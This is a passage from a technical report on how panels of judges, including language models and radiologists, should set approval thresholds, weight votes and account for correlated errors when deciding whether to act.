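The tables assume that judges share errors equally on good and bad actions, but they may not. A fraudulent proposal may come with forged evidence meant to convince every reviewer, while an honest proposal has nothing that would make all the reviewers wrongly reject it.

Suppose that 5% of bad actions come with a misleading report that leads each of the five judges to approve with probability 95%, and that good actions never come with one. In all other cases the judges err independently, as in the running example. All five judges approve 42% of good actions and 3.9% of bad ones, so a unanimous vote is about 11 times as likely for a good action as for a bad one. Exactly four approve 40% of good actions and 1.3% of bad ones, so a four-to-one vote is about 31 times as likely for a good action. The four-to-one vote is stronger evidence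 for acting because a misleading report would probably have led all five judges to approve.

At κ = 20, the group should act if exactly four of the five judges approve, but not if all five do. No k-of-N rule can do this, because a rule that acts on four approvals also acts on five. Every threshold in this example is worse than never acting. Acting on exactly four approvals would be better, with a loss of 0.86. The group could treat a unanimous vote as a reason to check the evidence that all the judges relied on.

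Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same effect in police identity parades. They used figures from earlier experiments, in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of parades are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls with each further one. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses provide less evidence of guilt than three.

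Gunn and colleagues cite a precedent from ancient Jewish law, under which the Sanhedrin, a court with 23 members in ordinary capital cases, acquitted a defendant whom all its judges found guilty. In their model, the bias is equally common for guilty and innocent suspects, so overwhelming agreement gradually becomes uninformative. But if the shared mistake occurs only with bad actions, as in the forged report example, agreement can become evidence against acting.

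Li and Hai derive a similar result from the one-factor model when ρ is higher for bad actions than for good ones. In their example, nine judges each approve 75% of good actions and 25% of bad ones, and a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than eight approvals. They also checked 162 combinations of settings, varying the two correlations separately. More approvals failed to mean stronger evidence in 38 of them. All 38 had unequal correlations, though unequal correlations don't always have this effect. An organisation with unequal correlations should therefore calculate the loss for every k, because the formula for k assumes that each further approval strengthens the evidence.

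### Older results on correlated votes

According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still outperform the average voter when votes are correlated, under conditions on the voters' average competence and overall dependence. Ladha also showed that negative dependence between groups, where one group tends to be right when another is wrong, can make a majority more accurate even if some voters are poorly informed.

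Dietrich and Spiekermann explain why large groups remain fallible. If judges don't influence one another, their errors are independent given their common causes. But some of those causes are misleading, and then each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. Condorcet's theorem requires judges to be independent and more likely right than wrong in every case, and these conditions rarely hold together in realistic problems. In the running example with ρ = 0.5, the misleading cases are the 7.9% of bad actions for which the shared error is large enough to make most judges approve. Adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely in those cases. Dietrich and Spiekermann's earlier paper, *Independent opinions?* (2013), distinguishes four notions of independence. Which one applies depends on how people interact and what evidence they share.

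In the one-factor model, extra judges eventually stop helping, but they never hurt if the group uses the best rule for its size. With other kinds of dependence, they can make the group less accurate. Kaniovski (2008) found that enlarging a jury with positively correlated votes can reduce its accuracy up to a certain size, beyond which more jurors help again. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) models groups, such as animals choosing where to go, whose members rely on several cues, some of which look the same to everyone. Accuracy rose steadily with group size in only a minority of the modelled environments, and the best size was often small. National Geographic reported that groups of 5 to 20 made better decisions than an infinitely large crowd.

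In a simplified example, each judge relies half the time on a shared report, which is right in 60% of cases, and otherwise on private evidence, which is right 90% of the time. Each judge is then right 95% of the time when the report is right, but only 45% of the time when it is wrong. Overall, a single judge is right in 75% of cases. A majority vote is right in 76.6% of cases with three judges, 76.2% with five and about 73% with 21. A very large group always follows the report, so it is right in 60% of cases. Small groups do better because, when the report is wrong, the judges who used private evidence are sometimes in the majority by chance. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* describes the same pattern, in which the correlated cue has more influence as a group grows.

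*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* notes that two panels can have the same average correlation and very different accuracy. The average is a useful warning sign, but the best threshold depends on how often each number of approvals occurs. Karge (2026) in *Bridging Dependence* translates an older model, in which an outside opinion leader sways voters, into ordinary correlations, which makes it easier to apply results from one model of dependence to another.

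### An experiment with 28 language models

Li and Hai tested whether modelling shared error improves the choice of threshold. They used 20 models with openly available weights, from ten families, and eight models available only through online services, each from a different provider. The models approved or rejected items in four tasks with known answers. Besides the mathematical solutions and computer programs described earlier, they checked 400 factual claims against evidence and 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model voted on every item once at a setting that makes its answers nearly repeatable and three times with some randomness, for a total of 174,384 votes.

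Li and Hai used half of the items for estimation and the other half for testing. They drew committees of three to nine votes and chose a threshold for each committee at five values of κ between 0.25 and 4. They compared three methods: always using a majority, choosing the best threshold assuming independence, and choosing the best threshold using the measured correlations.

| Method | Average loss (never acting = 100) |
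|---|---|
| Majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Best threshold, with measured correlations | 50.77 |

Choosing the threshold by cost accounted for about 82% of the total improvement over a majority. Modelling the correlations added 1.73 points (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33). It changed the calculated threshold in about 41% of cases, so in many of them the choice between neighbouring thresholds can't have mattered much. Modelling the correlations improved the prediction of losses more clearly, explaining 96.7% of the variation in loss on the test items, compared with 84.0% under independence.

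The measured correlation ρ between openly available models from different families was high, averaging 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. The middle 90% of these estimates ran from about 0.24 to 0.85. Across that range, if each model is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of unlimited size would still make between 21% and 90% as many errors as a single model. Repeated votes from the same model were nearly identical, with a median ρ of 1.00, so asking one model several times is in effect using a single judge. Taking a majority of three such votes reduced the loss by only 0.001.

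After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found that models from the same family were no more alike in their errors than models from different families. Larger panels helped only a little. Increasing the size of randomly chosen panels from 3 models to 25 reduced the loss by 0.05 to 0.07 in three tasks but raised it by 0.025 in mathematics.

These results are a modest test of the method for dangerous decisions. The test items came from the same four benchmarks as the estimation items, so they don't show how well a threshold would transfer to a new kind of case. The highest κ was 4, far below the values that a possible catastrophe would imply. In the running example, ignoring a ρ of 0.5 at κ = 20 raises the loss by 0.45, so modelling correlations may matter more when stakes are high. The experiment doesn't test this. The estimates also needed considerable repair. Some models approved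 or rejected nearly everything, which leaves their correlations undefined, and 77% of the committees' correlation tables were inconsistent until Li and Hai adjusted them. All the judges were language models that had to answer in one word.

### Shared errors in other panels of AI models

Other researchers have found similar overlap with different tasks and methods. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify the relationship between pairs of sentences. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

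effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1) × average correlation between judges' mistakes)

The average correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 votes. At these models' error rates, a correlation of 0.39 corresponds to ρ of about 0.59, almost the same as Li and Hai's figure for different models and tasks. By the same formula, the five judges in the running example are worth 2.4 votes at ρ = 0.5.

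The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the items. Its best member was right on 71.8%, and a simulated panel of independent judges with the same error rates was right on about 94%. On two other sets of items, the best member was more accurate than the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

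Some of this overlap may come from the answer key. Many of Kohli's items are ambiguous, and if all nine models choose a reasonable minority reading, they are all marked wrong. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators were worth roughly twice as many votes as the model panel.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody knows in advance which model to believe, which limits the use of that last figure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more errors. If that continues,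 better models will make each judge more reliable without making panels more independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that two providers' models share confident errors, but both were wrong on only 12 questions in its sample, and the result was not statistically significant.

These multiple-choice results need careful interpretation because judges can get the same question wrong without choosing the same wrong option. A vote to approve or reject has only one wrong answer, so a panel's reliability depends on whether its members fail on the same items.

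Models' forecasting errors overlap too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models' errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone gives every forecaster a similar error. The human range comes from a separate study, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

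### Measuring and reducing shared error

The test on past cases that estimates approval rates can also measure shared error, as long as every judge assesses the same cases. The organisation calculates the correlations for good and bad cases separately. For two judges with the same approval rate, the correlation between their votes on bad cases is

(share of bad cases that both approve − p_B²) / (p_B × (1 − p_B))

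Statistical software can convert this to ρ using tetrachoric correlation. Estimates from a single pair are rough, so averaging over all pairs helps. Kohli found that the effective number of votes settled once the panel had judged about 200 items.

Counting the bad cases that a majority approves also gives an early warning of shared mistakes. If five judges like those in the running example assess 200 bad cases, a majority should approve about 6 if errors are independent and about 21 if ρ is 0.5. Unanimous mistakes are a poorer indicator in a sample this size, because there would be only about three even at ρ = 0.5.

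If the organisation has too few cases to estimate ρ, it can compare thresholds over a plausible range of values. At κ = 20, requiring five approvals instead of four raises the expected loss by 0.34 if errors are independent, but lowers it by 0.45 if ρ is 0.5. At ρ = 0.25 the two thresholds are nearly equal. Someone who thinks these three values of ρ are about equally likely should therefore lean slightly towards unanimity.

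Reducing the overlap usually helps more than adding similar judges. If ρ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss for five judges at κ = 20 can fall from 0.71 to 0.56. Adding judges without limit while ρ stays at 0.5 would cut it only to 0.50. Kohli similarly calculates that halving the correlation would raise the nine models' effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5.

Choosing judges from different model families is not enough to prevent shared mistakes. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.9 votes, fewer than the full panel. Rewording the instructions or weighting the votes in more sophisticated ways made almost no difference. Removing one model of average accuracy, whose errors overlapped heavily with two others', raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. An organisation can therefore measure how much the models' errors overlap and use that,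 along with individual accuracy, to choose its panel.

There is mixed evidence on whether asking models to reason before they vote reduces correlation. In Kohli's test, it raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Li and Hai found that it lowered correlations on bad items for eleven openly available models in all four tasks, but only two of the reductions were statistically clear when they compared the same pairs of models. They detected no change for the eight models available only through online services.

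Dietrich and Spiekermann's list of common causes suggests changing what the judges work from. An organisation can give some judges raw data instead of the proposer's summary, ask others to use a different method, and appoint someone to check the documents everyone relies on. These changes may make each judge somewhat less accurate, so the organisation should measure approval rates and correlations again afterwards. It could also mix people and AI models, whose mistakes may have different causes, but Kohli leaves open whether such panels would reduce shared mistakes.

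## Counting votes or combining estimates

A yes-or-no vote discards most of what a judge has learned. In the running example, an estimate of +0.1 is 1.2 times as likely if the action is good as if it is bad, while an estimate of +2.5 is about 150 times as likely. Judges with either estimate would approve, and a vote count gives both approvals the same weight, 5.3 to 1 in favor of the action being good.

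Counting votes instead of combining estimates can reverse the decision. Suppose four judges estimate an action's value at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a fifth at −2. A rule requiring four approvals allows the action, although the five estimates together favour "bad" by about 13 to 1. If the estimates are instead 1.8, 1.5, 1.2, −0.1 and −0.2, the same rule blocks the action, although together they favour "good" by more than 4,000 to 1.

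### The best bar for an average

As before, an estimate of x is evidence of e²ˣ to 1 that the action is good. If the judges' errors are independent, these ratios multiply, so the combined evidence from N estimates with an average of m is

e²ˣ¹ × e²ˣ² × … × e²ˣᴺ = e²ᴺᵐ

As with votes, the group should act if this ratio is at least κ. Taking logarithms gives the bar for the average:

m ≥ ln κ / (2N)

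With κ = 20, the best bar is 1.5 for one judge deciding alone, 0.30 for the average of five judges, and 0.07 for the average of twenty. The organisation can be less strict with a larger group because its average is more reliable. If actions are worth +v or −v and each judge's noise has standard deviation σ, the bar for N judges is σ² × ln κ / (2Nv).

The average of five independent estimates has a noise of 1/√5, or 0.45. When both errors matter equally, the bar for the average is 0 and the group is wrong 1.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for a majority vote. At κ = 20, averaging lets through 0.18% of bad actions and misses 5.9% of good ones, for a loss of 0.10. Requiring four approvals from the five judges gives a loss of 0.24, mainly because it misses 18.1% of good actions. Even seven judges voting under their best threshold have a loss of 0.12, which is higher than the loss from averaging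 five estimates.

Shared errors narrow the gap between averaging estimates and counting votes, because averaging cannot remove them either. At ρ = 0.5 and κ = 20, the best bar for the average rises to 0.90 and its loss rises to 0.59, compared with a loss of 0.71 for the best count.

### When a vote is as good as an estimate

*When Is Voting Optimal?* (Ben-Yashar and Danziger, 2014) works out the best rule for judges who report probabilities. Each judge sees their own evidence, then states the probability that the action is good. The organisation converts each probability to odds, divides it by the prior odds that the action is good, and multiplies the results. It acts if the product exceeds a critical value, written κ here.

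Dividing each judge's odds by the prior odds prevents the group from counting the prior once per judge. If 90% of proposals are good, a judge who has learned nothing about a proposal should give it a 90% chance of being good, or odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying the odds of five such judges would give 59,049 to 1 in favour, even though none of them had learned anything about the proposal. After the division, each of these judges contributes a factor of 1, which leaves the group's odds unchanged.

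Ben-Yashar and Danziger then prove that a weighted vote can reproduce this rule if and only if each judge's evidence can take at most two values. If a judge's report is always either favourable or unfavourable, each of known strength, the vote shows which one it was. By contrast, suppose one judge always has evidence of 3 to 1, for or against, and a second has evidence of 9 to 1 for, 9 to 1 against, or no evidence either way. Both errors matter equally. The second judge should prevail when their evidence is 9 to 1, and the first should decide when the second has none. But the second judge can only vote for or against, so having no evidence produces the same vote as one of the strong reports.

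The "only if" part means that voting cannot be the best method in general, though it can be in particular cases. For example, when one judge decides alone, a yes-or-no vote works as well as an estimate if the judge uses the right cutoff for saying yes.

Ben-Yashar and Danziger show that allowing abstentions extends the result to three values, and that options such as voting "strongly" or "weakly" for a proposal extend it further. The next table gives the losses for the running example. Judges who may abstain do so when their estimate is between −0.5 and 0.5, and a vote is strong when the estimate is above 1 or below −1.

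| What each judge reports | Best group rule at κ = 20 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | At least four approvals | 0.24 |
| Approve, abstain or reject | At least two more approvals than rejections | 0.16 |
| Strongly or weakly for or against | A score in which a strong vote counts 3.4 times as much as a weak one | 0.14 |
| A numerical estimate | An average of at least 0.30 | 0.10 |

Abstention alone closes about half of the gap between votes and estimates, and it asks very little of the judges.

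Ben-Yashar and Danziger also compare groups whose members each receive three private signals about the right choice. Six people who pool their odds always do better than seven who vote by simple majority. If each signal is right 60% of the time, the six are right 80.1% of the time and the seven 79.7%. The same six would be right only 76.2% of the time if they voted and settled ties with a coin toss.

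### Why an organisation might still count votes

The calculation assumes that judges can put accurate numbers on their opinions. Most reviewers can say whether a proposal should go ahead, but few have practice estimating its value or the odds that it is harmful. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a majority vote partly because people already use and accept it. They add that outliers have little influence on its result.

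Suppose one of the five judges misreads a decimal point and estimates the value of a bad action at +10. If the other four estimates are all close to −1, the average is about 1.2, well above the bar of 0.30, and the group acts. If the group counted votes instead, the mistake would add one approval.

| Group rule | Loss at κ = 20 with ordinary estimates | Bad actions approved if one judge estimates +10 |
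|---|---|---|
| Average of all five, at least 0.30 | 0.10 | 98.8% |
| Average of the middle three, at least 0.34 | about 0.13 | about 3% |
| Median, at least 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.2% |
| Four approvals, with bars at 0 | 0.24 | 1.4% |

Averaging is the better rule only if such mistakes are rare. If more than about one bad proposal in 140 gets an estimate of +10, counting votes has the lower loss. Dropping the highest and lowest estimates before averaging keeps most of the advantage of averaging and most of the protection that counting gives, but it fails if two judges make the same extreme mistake.

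An extremely low estimate also hurts vote counting. If one of five judges always estimates −10, a rule requiring four approvals passes only half of the good actions, because the other four judges must all approve. Averaging all five estimates passes almost none of them.

Judges may also use different scales. If one judge's numbers are always ten times too large, that judge nearly decides alone when estimates are averaged, and the loss at κ = 20 is 1.4, which is worse than never acting. The judge's votes are unaffected, since multiplying an estimate by ten doesn't change whether it is above zero.

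Overconfidence does less damage when all the judges share it than when one judge in an otherwise careful group is overconfident. If all five judges think their noise is 0.5 when it is 1, they report odds that are far too extreme, and a group that multiplies those odds acts whenever the average estimate exceeds 0.07. Its loss is 0.18, which is lower than the 0.24 from counting votes.

### Judges of unequal skill

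When judges differ in skill, equal votes waste information even if each judge only says yes or no. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the weights that maximise the chance of a correct decision. A judge who is right with probability p should have a weight of

w = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, add the prior and the costs. In the notation used here, the group should act if

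(total weight of judges who approve) − (total weight of judges who reject) ≥ ln κ

Both results assume that judges err independently and recognise good and bad actions equally well. If a judge recognises one kind better than the other, an approval needs a weight of ln(p_G/p_B) and a rejection needs a weight of ln[(1 − p_B)/(1 − p_G)], where p_G and p_B are the judge's approval rates for good and bad actions.

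Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. Either of the two best members deciding alone is right 90% of the time, while a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time and a weighted vote 92.7%. The weighted vote follows the two best members when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't.

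In a group of three whose members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the third member should decide alone, because their weight of 0.85 exceeds the other two combined (0.20 + 0.41 = 0.61). If the weakest member improves from 55% to 65%, their weight rises to 0.62 and a simple majority becomes the best rule. A member's influence therefore depends on who else is in the group, even though their weight depends only on their own skill.

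Nitzan and Paroush derive the general condition for one expert to decide alone. The expert's weight must exceed the sum of all the other weights plus the absolute value of ln κ. An expert who joins four judges from the running example should overrule all four only if the expert is right about 790 times for each mistake when κ = 1, or about 15,800 times when κ = 20. Another corollary covers judges whom the group can ignore because their combined weight can never change the outcome. A third gives the condition for ignoring everyone, which is the "never act" case for equally skilled judges.

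When the stakes are high, an expert who could otherwise decide alone may have only a veto. For example, a panel might have one judge who is right 95% of the time and four who are right 65% of the time.

| κ | Best weighted rule | Loss | Best rule with equal votes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The expert decides | 0.10 | Majority | 0.28 |
| 20 | The expert and at least three others must approve | 0.59 | Unanimity | 0.85 |

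At κ = 20, the expert's approval alone is no longer enough, but the expert's rejection still blocks the action because the other four together cannot outweigh the expert.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) point out in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* that a rule that weights voters differently cannot be anonymous, because whoever counts the votes must know who cast each one. An organisation that wants secret ballots can have one trusted person apply the weights and announce only the result.

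Weighting votes also adds little when a panel has only two judges. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes that if two judges of unequal skill vote, the best rule is right exactly as often as the better judge alone, because the better judge wins every disagreement. The weaker judge becomes useful if both report estimates. For example, a judge with noise 1 is right 84.1% of the time, and a judge with noise 2 is right 69.1% of the time. If each estimate is weighted by one over the square of its noise, the pair is right 86.8% of the time, because the weaker judge can tip the balance when the stronger one is nearly undecided.

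### Weights when nobody knows who is skilled

These weights require the organisation to know each judge's skill. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, observe that when it has only records of past cases, no rule based on those records is best for every possible set of skills.

The obvious method, putting each judge's observed success rate into the formula, is dangerous when records are short. If five judges from the running example are each tested on ten cases, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right, and the formula gives any such judge infinite weight. If only one judge has a perfect record, that judge decides alone, and the group is wrong 15.9% of the time instead of 3.1% with equal votes.

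A more cautious choice is to set each weight to the observed success rate minus one half. Berend and Kontorovich show that this works for large committees even with very short records, but it cannot make full use of one outstanding expert. A judge who is right 99.9% of the time would have a weight of 0.499, so four judges who are right 80% of the time, with a combined weight of 1.2, could overrule the expert. With the logarithmic weights, the expert would prevail by 6.9 to 5.5.

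A Bayesian method lies between these. If every level of skill is equally likely beforehand, a judge who got r out of n cases right should get a weight of ln[(r + 1)/(n − r + 1)]. A judge who got ten out of ten right then has a weight of 2.4, about twice the 1.1 of a judge who got eight out of ten.

Estimating weights reliably takes many cases. Berend and Kontorovich prove a sufficient condition under which about 3,400 cases per judge are enough to be 95% sure that all five weights in the running example are within 0.5 of their true values. That guarantee is very conservative, and an ordinary statistical approximation suggests about 200. When judges have no track record, colleagues can rate one another's competence, as Shapley and Grofman suggest. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who turn their perceptions of each expert's competence into logarithmic weights. Such ratings may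 reflect seniority or confidence more than skill.

Equal votes work as well as weighted votes if the judges' skills are close enough. In a panel whose members are right 90%, 85%, 80%, 80% and 80% of the time, the two best have a combined weight of 3.9 and the other three 4.2, so no minority can outweigh a majority. At κ = 1, the best weighted rule is therefore a simple majority. An organisation without good records should probably use equal votes unless it has a strong reason to think that one or two judges are far better than the rest.

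### Sharing the evidence before judging

Judges can also share their evidence and then decide together. Bostrom and colleagues call this a first line of defence against the unilateralist's curse and regard fully shared information as ideal. If the five judges in the running example explained their evidence perfectly, each would have the same evidence that the average contains, so the loss would be 0.10 at κ = 20.

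Discussion can also reveal dangers that counting votes or averaging estimates would miss. Suppose one reviewer knows that a cleaning agent is acidic and another knows that acid corrodes the storage vessel. Neither fact suggests danger alone, so both approve, but a short conversation might lead them to put the two facts together. It would also expose a judge's error, such as a misread decimal point.

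Bostrom and colleagues list several obstacles. Communication takes time and effort, and actors who could each go ahead may not know about each other. When the disputed action is releasing information, sharing the evidence is what some judges want to prevent. People can also still disagree after hearing all the facts that are easy to communicate. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people with the same prior cannot disagree once their probabilities are common knowledge, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people share the same prior.

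Two people who discuss a judgment can do worse than the better of them would alone. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* (Hsieh, Fifić and Yang, 2020) describes earlier work by Bahrami and colleagues in which pairs looked for an odd target and shared how confident they were. Pairs did better than their better member only if the weaker member was at least 40% as sensitive as the stronger one, and otherwise did worse. Hsieh and colleagues' own two experiments also found a benefit mainly in pairs with similar abilities.

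A simple model gives almost the same figure. Suppose each member reports how far their estimate is from the bar, in units of their own noise, and the pair adds the two numbers. If the members' sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. This exceeds the better member's sensitivity only if the weaker member is more than √2 − 1, or 0.41, times as sensitive. Reporting odds instead would keep a weaker member from making the pair worse, because a less sensitive judge's odds are closer to even. But people need to know how good they are to report accurate odds, and weak judges may not.

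Discussion also undermines the independence that a vote count relies on. Suppose the first of five judges shares an estimate, and the other four each move theirs halfway towards it. Each of those four is now wrong 7.9% of the time instead of 15.9%, but the majority vote is wrong 6.2% of the time, twice as often as before, because the first judge's error affects every vote.

Once the five judges have shared everything, they all have the same estimate and vote the same way, so requiring one approval or five makes no difference. If they keep their bars at 0, they approve whenever the pooled evidence favours "good" at all. The loss at κ = 20 is then 0.27, slightly higher than if they had never spoken and the organisation had required four approvals. To get the full benefit of discussion, the judges have to raise their own bars to 0.30, because the number of approvals required no longer adjusts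 for the prior and the costs.

An organisation can get some of both benefits by collecting private votes or estimates before the discussion. It calculated k for these votes. If the discussion reveals a fact that some judges lacked, as with the acid and the vessel, the organisation can ask everyone to assess the action again. If it reveals only that a respected colleague disagrees, the first votes are better evidence than revised ones.

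## Testing a threshold on past cases

A calculated threshold is only as reliable as the approval rates and correlations it is based on. The test on past cases that measures those rates also allows a direct check, since it shows how often the panel would have decided wrongly under each possible threshold. As before, every judge votes alone on every case, under the instructions that will apply in practice.

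### Choosing on one half and checking on the other

Suppose the five judges from the running example vote on 200 good and 200 bad actions, and the organisation sets aside half of each kind. If the judges perform exactly as expected, their votes on the remaining 100 good and 100 bad actions look like this.

| Approvals received | Good actions | Bad actions | Loss at κ = 20 if this number is the threshold |
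|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 42 | 20 (always act) |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 11.60 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 42 | 0 | 0.58 |

This tally gives both error rates for every threshold. If the group requires three approvals, three of the 100 bad actions pass, which adds 0.03 × 20 = 0.60 to the loss. The group also blocks three good actions, which adds 0.03. Requiring four approvals gives the lowest measured loss, 0.18. This is slightly below the true loss of 0.24 because about one bad action in 360 gets four approvals, so 100 bad actions will usually include none.

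The organisation then applies the chosen threshold to the half of the cases it set aside, and compares the loss there with that of a majority, a single judge and never acting. It needs this second half because the threshold with the lowest measured loss in the first half probably did well partly by chance. This is the same selection effect that produces the unilateralist's curse. All the votes on one case have to stay in the same half, and so should closely related cases, such as several proposals from one laboratory, because otherwise the second half would partly repeat the first.

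The choice between three and four approvals depends only on the cases that get exactly three. With 50 bad cases, there is a 24% chance that none of them gets exactly three approvals, and a majority then appears to have a loss of about 0.03, although its true loss is 0.65. The chance of wrongly preferring a majority falls to about 7% with 100 bad cases and 2% with 200.

An organisation with few cases can instead estimate p_G and p_B from all the individual votes and put them into the formula for k. In the example, with 50 good and 50 bad cases, this would wrongly choose a majority less than 1% of the time. But the formula assumes independent errors, while counting the panel's actual decisions doesn't, so it is worth doing both and comparing the results.

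If more judges took the test than will sit on the panel, the organisation can work out how every possible panel would have voted. When m of M judges approve a case, the chance that a random panel of N includes at least k of them is

sum over j from k to N of C(m, j) × C(M − m, N − j) / C(M, N)

If four of nine judges approve a bad action, a majority of all nine rejects it, but 36% of the 126 possible panels of five approve it.

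### Signs of a badly chosen threshold

When one error rate is near zero and the other is high, the threshold can be wrong, but the organisation should multiply the false go-ahead rate by κ before comparing them. At κ = 20, the best rule for the running example blocks 18.1% of good actions and passes 0.3% of bad ones, so a large gap between the rates can be correct. Under majority rule the two rates are equal, but false go-aheads contribute 0.62 to the loss and missed benefits only 0.03, so the threshold is too low.

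Lopsided errors that get worse as the panel grows more clearly suggest that the required share of approvals lies outside the range that *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* recommends, which is between p_B and p_G. An organisation can check for this pattern by comparing panels of three, five and nine members drawn from the same pool.

The best k may also differ between the two halves. In the running example, with 50 good and 50 bad cases in each half, this would happen more than 40% of the time, even though four approvals is the right answer. Disagreement on that scale mostly means there are too few cases. The organisation can split the cases at random many times and record how often each threshold performs best. If two thresholds do so about equally often, it should choose the one that would do less damage if κ turned out to be higher or lower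 than expected.

Finally, if the chosen rule does no better than a plain majority on the second half of the cases, the organisation has no evidence that its tuning helped. If the rule does no better than never acting, the panel is not yet accurate enough for decisions with that κ.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) ran this kind of test in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, using 101 radiologists and 182 mammograms whose true status was known from follow-up. The radiologists worked separately and produced 16,813 readings, about 92 for each mammogram. The researchers then drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and compared majority, quorum and weighted quorum rules, the last of which gave more accurate radiologists more weight.

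The action here is recalling a woman for further tests. A false go-ahead is a needless recall, and a missed benefit is a cancer that nobody follows up. The needless recall is the less serious error, which on its own would favor a low threshold, but κ also includes the prior odds, and most women who attend screening do not have cancer. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer and missing a cancer is 200 times as bad as a needless recall, κ is 199/200, or about 1.

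A single radiologist recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of those without it. Wolf and colleagues used half of the mammograms to set the quorum and the other half to test it, and repeated this 2,500 times with new groups and new halves.

| | Cancers missed | Needless recalls |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 23.8% | 33.6% |
| Five, with the quorum set to catch more cancers | 13.9% | about 33.6% |
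| Five, with the quorum set to avoid needless recalls | about 23.8% | 22.6% |

The choice between the last two rows depends on κ. Their losses are equal at κ = 0.099/0.110 = 0.9, and below that the quorum that catches more cancers is better. With 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the organisation should choose that quorum if a missed cancer is more than about 220 times as bad as a needless recall.

Both gains are a little over half of what five independent radiologists would have achieved. By the binomial formula, five such readers could have missed only about 6% of cancers with the same rate of needless recalls, or cut needless recalls to about 12% while catching as many cancers. The real groups probably fell short because some mammograms mislead most radiologists. Differences in skill do not explain the shortfall, since the groups were drawn at random from the whole pool.

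All three rules also did better than the best radiologist in each group, and groups of nine achieved most of the improvement. The weighted quorum was slightly more accurate than the plain quorum, which was more accurate than the majority. The differences were small because the best quorum for these readers was close to a majority. Wolf and colleagues' basic method puts the best quorum halfway between the two recall rates, at 54.9%, and the formula for a large independent panel gives 55.6%.

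The second half of the mammograms came from the same screening registries as the first, and the same radiologists read both. The test therefore shows that a quorum carries over to new images, but not that it carries over to new readers or hospitals. Repeating the split 2,500 times makes the averages precise but adds no new mammograms. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers, so they may have recommended recalling patients more readily than they would in a clinic.

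Wolf and colleagues suggest saving effort by having two radiologists read each mammogram and calling in a larger group only when they disagree. If the first two make the same mistake, the larger group is not called in to correct it.

### Doctors of different skill

The mammography groups beat their best members on average, but not every group beats its best member. *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2016) used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors to test a majority rule and a rule that follows the most confident doctor. Under either rule, a group did better than its best doctor when its doctors were similarly accurate, and worse when their accuracy differed too much.

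This fits the earlier result on when one expert should decide alone. If the best of three independent doctors is right 85% of the time and the other two are each right 75% of the time, a majority is right 88.1% of the time. If the other two are each right only 65% of the time, the majority is right 80.9% of the time, and the hospital would do better to follow the best doctor.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, a statement about the study, therefore recommends accuracy as a key criterion for grouping doctors, such as two radiologists who read the same mammogram. This requires testing the doctors' accuracy before the group forms. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, a study of spinal images, used 70% of its cases to identify the best reader and measure how similar the readers were, and the other 30% to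 compare the rules. If an organisation picked its best judge and measured that judge's accuracy on the same cases, luck would make the judge look better than they are.

Kurvers and colleagues score doctors by Youden's index, the share of cancers a doctor catches minus the share of healthy patients the doctor wrongly flags. In this report's notation, the index is p_G − p_B, which equals 1 minus the loss at κ = 1. Like a single accuracy figure, it can therefore favour the wrong doctor when κ is much larger than 1.

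### Fingerprints and forecasts

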